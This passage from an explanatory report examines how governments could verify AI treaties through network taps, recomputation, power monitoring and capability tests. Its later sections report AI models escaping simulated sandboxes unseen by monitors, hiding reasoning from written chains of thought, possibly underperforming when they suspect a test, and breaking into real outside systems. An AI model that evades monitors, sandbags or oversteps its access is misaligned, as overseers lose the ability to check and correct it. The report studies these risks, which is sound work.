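Developers could get around the limit by exchanging less data, as they already do when they train across distant sites. If a cheating developer shrank each exchange a hundredfold, each one would take 17 minutes. Chips that exchanged corrections after every hour of work would then lose less than a quarter of their time, though the resulting model might be worse. Limits that suit text would also interfere with legitimate services that produce video.

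A slow link also doesn't stop a group of chips from training a model by itself. At an H100's practical speed, 128 chips would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Connection limits therefore work well only for enforcing high caps.

### Recording traffic and repeating the work

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Engineers can add taps to existing data centers, either on the link to the outside world or between machines inside, as Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could use them without getting to read the traffic. In outline, it would work like this:

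1. The tap turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents but changes if anyone alters them.
2. The operator keeps the traffic and the inspector gets the fingerprints, so the operator can't rewrite the records later.
3. The inspector picks some fingerprints at random. For each one, the operator has to produce the original data, and the model and code that it says were involved.
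4. Machines in a sealed room with no network connection check the data against the fingerprint, run the job again and compare the results.
5. Only the verdict leaves the room.

An operator that had secretly trained a model would have traffic that no permitted job could explain. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only what enters and leaves the data center, which would take far fewer devices than tapping every rack. But a hidden run could do most of its work without sending data in or out of the building. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared jobs accounted for the chips' time and that nobody was carrying drives out of the building.

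Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced proprietary hardware. Inspectors would also learn little from taps if the operator encrypts the traffic and won't share the key.

Another difficulty is that two working computers can get different answers to the same sum. Chips round their results, so the order of additions matters. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Over trillions of operations, such differences could make an honest operator look like a cheat. Inspectors could accept small differences, but an operator could then hide cheating within the margin they allowed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification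 Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely removes this difficulty for inference. It shows that the rounding is predictable and reproduces it exactly with software that simulates the chip, so inspectors could insist on a perfect match.

A match proves that the declared program ran, but someone still has to decide whether the agreement allows it. If an operator honestly declares a forbidden training run, rerunning it in the sealed room will still produce a match. The parties would therefore need either a list of approved models and software or a way to examine the code inside the room.

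Cryptography might eventually let inspectors do these checks without a secure room. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that a computation took place without revealing a model's weights or data. MIRI treats such proofs as a backup plan, to be used if they mature. The two positions are compatible, because the proofs exist but take vastly more computing than the work they certify.

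### How many records would inspectors have to check?

Rerunning all the computation would take about as many chips as the original work, so inspectors would have to sample. If a violation affects a fraction f of the records, n random checks will all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1% and inspectors check 300 records, that chance is about 95%, and it is almost the same whether they draw the 300 from a million records or a billion. A violation one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many checks to catch with the same probability, so one that affects 0.01% of records would take about 30,000.

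The 95% figure depends on three conditions. The records have to cover everything the chips did, because sampling can't catch work that the tap never recorded. The operator has to hand over all the fingerprints before learning which ones the inspectors will pick. Inspectors also have to draw records individually from the whole data center. If they instead took 100 records from each of three racks, and the violation was confined to one rack in every hundred, their chance of catching it would be only 3%.

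Each check also has to identify violations reliably. If it misses half of them, the chance of detection falls to 78%. False alarms matter too. If one in a thousand accurate records fails by accident, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, which is why exact matching is so valuable.

In a data center with 100,000 H100s, hiding even 1% of the computing could mean hiding the work of 1,000 chips, enough to complete 10²⁵ FLOP in less than ten months. But if inspectors drew 300 new records every month and the conditions held, they would almost certainly catch a cheat within a year.

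### Measuring power

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, which an inspector can measure from outside the chip without reading any data. Researchers usually train a program to tell the two apart from many examples of each. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two such systems, one by Gargiulo and Kulp that was 97% accurate and one by Rahman and Tajdari that was 98% accurate. Both did worse against some disguises they hadn't been trained on, with detection falling as low as 43%. A second test by Gargiulo and Kulp brought their system's detection back up to at least 98%.

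Kimpson reversed the approach by using recordings of only permitted work as the reference and flagging anything unfamiliar as suspicious. At Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answered prompts, or trained a model openly or in disguise. On the main test day, the monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

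This is the best experimental result so far for a method that needs no examples of cheating, but it comes from one chip running a model about 6,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good rate for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these by investigating only when many chips raise the alarm together, but that would make smaller violations easier to hide.

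The recordings of permitted work used to set the alarm's threshold are the weak point. Kimpson simulated an operator who secretly trained a model while these recordings were being made. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings made the monitor completely miss one kind of disguised training. The monitor raised no extra alarms and still detected undisguised training, so an ordinary test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Inspectors would need another way to verify what the chip was doing during the recordings, such as repeating the work.

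As a simpler check, inspectors could also use power readings to estimate how much computing the whole site had done and see whether the declared jobs added up to that amount. A site that used too much electricity for its declared work, or took suspiciously long to do it, would have to explain why. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that outside sensors are imprecise and best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing.

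### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors could learn more from hardware-enabled mechanisms, because these sit inside the chip or right beside it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an influential early design. The chip's built-in software would pause at random moments, about once every ten days, and store a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a history of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would then examine randomly chosen chips for tampering, read the fingerprints, and ask the developer for the history behind them. They would check that the history was genuine with tests and partial reruns. Shavit thinks it's plausible that nobody could invent a false history to match the fingerprints, but leaves that as an open research problem.

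Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed. If there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP completed in a month would use about one chip in 7,800. Inspectors would have to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting such a run within a month of its completion. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

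The number of inspectors needed rises with the number of chips and falls with the size of the training run. Companies have now made more than 20 million frontier AI chips, and MIRI's cap is ten times lower. If all those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed, the same plan would need about 4,600 inspectors. It would also require features that many chips already in use don't have, and it would have to exempt some chips that do other work, such as climate modelling.

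Confidential computing, which some leading chips already offer, is closer to practical use. It keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the chip and produces a signed statement of which program ran there. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model privately. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, proposes extending such features to an entire data center and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access.

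The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that today's confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack a government could mount. The host has the chip in its own building and can take as long as it likes to break in. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features in 2024. Fixing a hardware flaw may require replacing the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives an example in which replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

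An alternative is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the AI chip's memory with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

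Such a device could also refuse to run forbidden work, so inspectors would have less need to find hidden data centers. But whoever controlled this function could shut down another country's computing. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger, though a government planning to cheat could then withhold its approval.

### A data center that both sides guard

Several of these methods need somewhere to examine the host's secrets without letting them out. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides build, maintain and guard. The host would send in the real data, and the center would check it against fingerprints taken earlier in the host's own data center, run the inspector's tests, and release only the results. The host wouldn't see the test questions, so it couldn't prepare its model for them.

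The fingerprints could come from confidential computing or from new network devices. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, since anyone cheating would then have to defeat two unrelated systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a different arrangement, in which the inspecting country supplies and operates the machines while the host guards the exits, blocks radio signals and checks what people carry out.

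*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called mutually trusted computing "a tall order". MIRI's newer design does not need a chip that both sides trust, because powerful machines repeat the work while much simpler devices compare fingerprints and control what leaves the room.

Even a slow leak might do serious damage. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a one-megabyte file describing a new training method would take a little over two hours. Military users would have even more to lose, since their prompts could reveal their plans. Harack and colleagues suggest exploring data centers in shipping containers, which armies could move to undisclosed locations while monitoring continued. They also advise governments to keep AI chips away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors checking the chips would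 not see it.

### Who would trust the monitoring equipment?

A rival could supply a network tap that spies on the host or contains a hidden switch to cut off the network in a crisis, while the host could supply one that fails to record whatever it wants to hide. AI chips raise the same worry, since China has reason to suspect chips designed by Nvidia and the United States has reason to suspect Huawei's.

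*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both countries use devices with the same simple, published designs, perhaps developed together. The devices would have no internet connection and could release only an agreed amount of data. The host would dismantle a random sample of them to look for hidden parts, and the inspector would regularly examine the seals on others. If a rival had doctored 5 devices out of 200, dismantling 40 would give the host about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one.

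Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a leading AI chip after it is made, and that the techniques that might come closest would destroy it. Meters and taps don't need such advanced components, so the two countries could make them together in older factories. They would still need a great many, perhaps millions if precise monitoring takes one device per chip. One per rack would be cheaper but less exact.

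### How soon could this work?

The optimistic case rests largely on the report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford and other institutions. They judged what governments could verify under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, that better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of computing far more powerful, that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

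| Agreement | If governments started today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

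Harack and colleagues expect new features inside chips to take several years, but think focused work might produce separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. They say the cost, difficulty and time needed to get these devices into every relevant data center are largely unknown. Both of their schemes also depend on a neutral data center, and their list of research needs includes a roadmap to one, so it had not yet reached the planning stage. They make a good case that verification is possible, but give little support for any particular date.

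*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious about the technology, and says the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research before they can be used. But it also says physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so governments with enough political will wouldn't have to wait for the best devices.

In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, describe three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, the first would include site visits, the second cryptographic proofs, and the third monitoring devices built into data centers. They say some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Doing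 that research jointly is at least as important as the classification, because neither government is likely to rely on a device that only the other's engineers have tested.

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which uses network taps and recomputation on one rack of H200s. The firm says it is also working on power analysis, traffic fingerprinting and memory wiping. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a May 2026 workshop on how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew over 100 researchers and engineers.

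The start-up Lucid Computing is testing a more complete system on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. Its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the system is meant to check where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them. The institute's own experts will try to defeat the system without showing Lucid their plan in advance, and will publish the results even if they defeat it. This kind of test is more valuable than another demonstration by an inventor, but so far Lucid has described targets for the 18-month project and has not reported the outcome of any attack.

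One of those targets is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, an error that size could hide 10,000 chips, enough for the secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier. Lucid Computing says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips remains unsolved. It also cites Amodo's assessment that the algorithms for recomputation have made significant progress, but that the secure servers, the physical security and the checks that taps are installed properly are not on track. According to that assessment, organised attempts to break a recomputation system had not started.

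### Switching chips off

If a crisis came before any of this was ready, governments could still agree to switch chips off. Inspectors can confirm that a rack is drawing no power, seal it and leave a camera running, without learning anything about the models or the customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such temporary pauses among the steps an inspector could demand after finding ambiguous signs of cheating.

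Shutting down 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million if each rents for $2 an hour, and hospitals and businesses that depend on the chips would lose service. A shutdown is therefore easier to justify for a few suspicious racks or a short emergency than as a permanent arrangement.

Before the chips restart, inspectors might want to make sure that no forbidden model remains in memory. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a method in which inspectors send the operator enough random numbers to fill the entire memory, then ask for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so an operator that returns them all has no room left for anything else. Amodo's engineers want this to take minutes, not hours or days, and accept that a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe.

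Verifying that some chips are off also doesn't show what the remaining chips are doing. A government that switched off half its chips under observation could use the other half for a forbidden training run, which would take about twice as long as it would with all of them.

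## Can tests show whether a model has crossed an agreed limit?

Inspectors who could count every chip and check every job still wouldn't know how capable the resulting models were. Better training methods are already weakening compute thresholds. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A treaty that banned only training runs above that size would have allowed them.

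Some proposals therefore limit what a model can do, regardless of what it cost to develop. This requires a score that tracks danger, means the same thing in both countries, and keeps rising as models improve. Scores on ordinary benchmarks eventually stop rising. On MMLU, a well-known exam for AI models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, no model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

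Companies now want high test scores, but a company close to a legal limit would want low ones. It could train a model to fail certain questions, or test it without the tools it normally uses. A model that solves a problem clearly has the ability, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or someone may have hidden it. Tests can therefore show that a model has crossed a limit much more easily than they can show that it hasn't.

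### OpenAI's yardstick

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on exam questions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a perfect predictor would score 1. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the square root of 1/16 is 1/4.

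Developers usually report loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, and count fragments of text instead of whole words. The loss figures below are OpenAI's, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the middle columns convert them.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct fragment | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
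| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, which it expects |

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. In a November 30 essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits that evolve as safeguards improve. Neither essay names an outside body to check the measurements, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

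Loss has advantages for a treaty because it reflects better methods as well as more compute, and because a developer can watch it fall during pretraining and stop before reaching a limit. But the limits would need frequent review. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The whole series has only 13 models, so the recent rate is uncertain.

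### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, a gap due mainly to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

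Developers could also deliberately raise the loss without making the model weaker. Suppose a developer multiplies every probability its model gives by 0.9 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to a meaningless symbol. The loss rises by about 0.105, from 0.70 to about 0.80, for example, but the model still ranks the real fragments in the same order. An inspector with access to the model could reverse this change, but Kaplan expects that changes in training could have a similar effect with almost no disadvantage to the developer.

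Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

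The best evidence on how much progress a loss limit would miss comes from open-weight models. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve…*, compared 19 of them, released over 18 months, and estimated that capability rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity. This was 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on perplexity could therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into later training.

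That is a serious limitation, but a plan meant only to slow progress could still work despite it. Pachocki also proposed using loss alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's first objection is weaker against OpenAI's plan than against one that relies on loss alone.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two published curves are comparable. Even on the same text, one model might divide a passage into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.8 per fragment, while another divides it into 200 with an average of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well. Ivanov corrected for this and tested every model on the same texts, all newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs. Governments could do the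 same with closed models if developers brought the raw, pretrained versions to a secure facility.

Kaplan's own evidence has a similar weakness. Anthropic's index grew out of a public one but relies mostly on internal tests, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, according to *Epoch AI*, a profile of the group that compiles the public index. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the capability of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures would cover most of what loss misses, but they require testing how models behave, which is getting harder.

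Nobody knows which loss is dangerous, either, so negotiators who agreed on 0.70 would be guessing. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

### Reasoning that monitors can't read

OpenAI's proposal lets developers move past a limit once their monitoring is good enough, but its own research suggests that monitoring gets harder as perplexity falls. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a promising but possibly fragile way to catch an intention to misbehave. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study that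 Pachocki helped supervise, found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. It concludes that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor this way, though it calls its measures imperfect.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found the same trend. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any steps, so a monitor that relies on written reasoning would have had no reasoning to check. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested before it had managed only six-minute problems. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and competition mathematics isn't the same as planning a cyberattack.

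AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. The models left content out because they were told to, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do so in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all its rounds, and the 45% figure excludes those refusals. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill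 and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they anticipated. AISI says that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning.

A supporter of OpenAI's plan might not mind, because a limit tied to monitoring would then stay in place longer. But the companies would also have more reason to choose an easy milestone, and nobody outside them would have to approve their choice.

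### Models that suspect a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. When AISI checked the alignment of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation.

If inspectors run 1,000 trials and see no violation, they can be 95% confident that the model would break the rule less than 0.3% of the time, provided the trials are representative. But if the model behaved well in 960 of those trials only because it suspected a test, just 40 are informative, and the true rate could be as high as 7%. This is the pessimistic reading, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

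Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each test record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for reporting little or nothing about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to discount a good result. The information would matter even more in a treaty inspection, where a model might do worse on purpose to stay under a limit.

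### What METR could confirm

In October 2026, METR published a review that shows how much outsiders can establish when a company cooperates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. One of its eight main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also admitted that Anthropic might be underestimating both those capabilities and how often the models recognized tests.

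*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback didn't change METR's conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

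METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not accept much of the argument for it. A judgment like this goes out of date as soon as the models become more capable. Anyone who had read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring.

More access helped, but it didn't settle whether a model had crossed a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also drew on extensive internal data. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A treaty inspector would have to answer nearly the same question. After months of work with a willing company, the reviewers could say only that a crossing was plausible, and a government accused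 of crossing a treaty limit on that evidence would deny it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk about verifying safety claims, because companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

### What evaluators see from inside

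The embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposed law would work inside a developer with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Outside testers usually get a nearly finished model and whatever information the company chooses to share. With enough access, embedded evaluators could also examine models that the company never plans to release, versions from before safety training, and the records of agents working for its own staff. They could check for a hidden ability by training a copy of the model on a few examples of a task. If the copy's score jumped, the original model probably already had the ability.

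monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims that such evaluators could test at a developer, and report that the safety organisation Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. One claim is that monitors cover every place where the company uses its models internally. An evaluator could check this against the company's records. Another is that the monitors would notice an agent running outside the company's control. This is much harder to establish, because it concerns something that may never have happened there.

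Internal records can reveal incidents that outside tests would probably miss. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. It overlooked some records and found them in August only while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. An outsider testing the finished model would have had almost no chance of discovering the January break-in, which Anthropic itself had missed for seven months.

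Rival governments would struggle to accept such evaluators from each other. A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic would learn how the company trains its models, which is what American officials most want to protect. The Soviet monitors in Utah could do their job from outside the missile factory, but an evaluator looking for hidden abilities needs access inside the company. Each country could instead appoint its own evaluators and exchange the results, but neither would have much reason to believe that the other would share unfavourable findings. Amodei treats embedded evaluators and coordination with China as separate steps, and would keep export controls during the second.

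*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system both sides trust might eventually do the evaluation and reveal only the result. That would protect secrets, but both governments would first have to be convinced that the system was honest, and METR couldn't confirm the same kind of claim about Claude.

### What a rival could certify now

American companies already give a foreign government body, Britain's AISI, early access to test their frontier models. But Britain is an ally, the access is voluntary, and AISI has no power to stop a release. Between the United States and China, much would depend on the claim being tested.

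| Claim about a model | Could a rival certify it now? |
|---|---|
| It can do a particular task | Yes, by watching it solve new problems under controlled conditions |
| It is the same model that the developer uses | Partly, by comparing fingerprints of the weights, though a government might defeat the security of today's chips |
| It has a certain perplexity | Not yet, but a shared text and a secure facility would be enough to measure it |
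| It can't do a particular task | No, because it may be hiding the ability or need better tools |
| The developer has no stronger model | No, because a test covers only the models that inspectors receive |
| It will behave safely outside the test | No, because researchers don't know how to establish this even with the developer's help |

A capability limit would therefore work best as a tripwire. Governments could agree in advance that if any model demonstrated a certain ability, every party would stop training more capable ones until adequate safeguards were in place. Nobody would have to prove that a model was harmless, and if one developer hid its model's abilities, another company's model could still trigger the pause. But a test could detect the ability only after someone had built the model.

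## Which countries have to take part?

A shared tripwire works only if every country that could keep training has agreed to stop. One test for membership is therefore whether a country could defeat the agreement by staying out, either by building the AI that members had given up or by supplying chips, electricity or cover to someone else who did. Another test is whether a country's absence would make the agreement illegitimate. Bolivia could not defeat a cap on training, but Bolivians would live with the dangers of frontier AI, and with any delay the cap caused to new medicines, without having had a say.

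The stricter an agreement is, the more countries could defeat it. MIRI's draft treaty sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100 chips running at a practical speed would reach in 29 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 chips. Companies and universities in many countries could break the lower cap, but very few could break the higher one. A halt therefore needs far more member countries than a limit on the largest projects.

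### Two countries with four-fifths of the compute

Either the United States or China could defeat almost any limit on frontier AI development alone. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. The group traces chips through customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported. China has about 18% of the total number of chips, but it relies on less powerful ones.

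Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American developers lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. No other country comes close to either. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

China's largest sites are much smaller than America's. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much power the buildings could use. They then matched that power to the chips Huawei was selling shortly before each building opened, and estimated a capacity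 of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

Even so, 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days if they ran as efficiently as real H100s, and in a few months if they ran much less efficiently. China might well lose an unrestricted race, but just one of its data centers could exceed a cap it had not accepted.

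### Who could cut off the chips

Some countries with no frontier developer could still hold up everyone else, because no country makes the leading AI chips by itself. The market shares in the table come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses data from around 2021. The list of processor and memory makers comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

| Stage | What happens | Main suppliers | Who could block it |
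|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software | American companies, which sell 96% of the software | United States |
| Lithography | Machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs | ASML for the finest patterns; two Japanese companies for 96% of the tools that coat the discs | Netherlands, Japan |
| Layering and etching | Other machines add thin layers of material and carve them | American and Japanese companies | United States, Japan |
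| Manufacture and packaging | Factories turn the discs into processors and join them to memory | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Memory | Factories stack the fast memory that feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | South Korea, mostly |

Design is the easiest stage to work around. Lin points out that software and designs are easier to transfer than physical equipment, and that China already has a meaningful share of the wider market for designing processors. Lithography is much harder to work around, because the most advanced machines are about the size of a bus and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has made do with an older type that Japan's Nikon also makes, so a Dutch ban on both types would need Japanese support. Both governments already restrict sales of the newest machines and some of the older ones.

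Memory is currently in the shortest supply. All three manufacturers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Governments can also use their leverage over memory quickly. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of fast memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls effectively closed that market.

A government may not be able to control a supplier that is based or operates in its country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records separately where companies have their headquarters and where the work happens. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one element comes from Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four come from Vietnamese territory. The Swiss government would have to persuade companies to stop production abroad,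 while Vietnam's could close a factory but might not control the foreign company that owns it.

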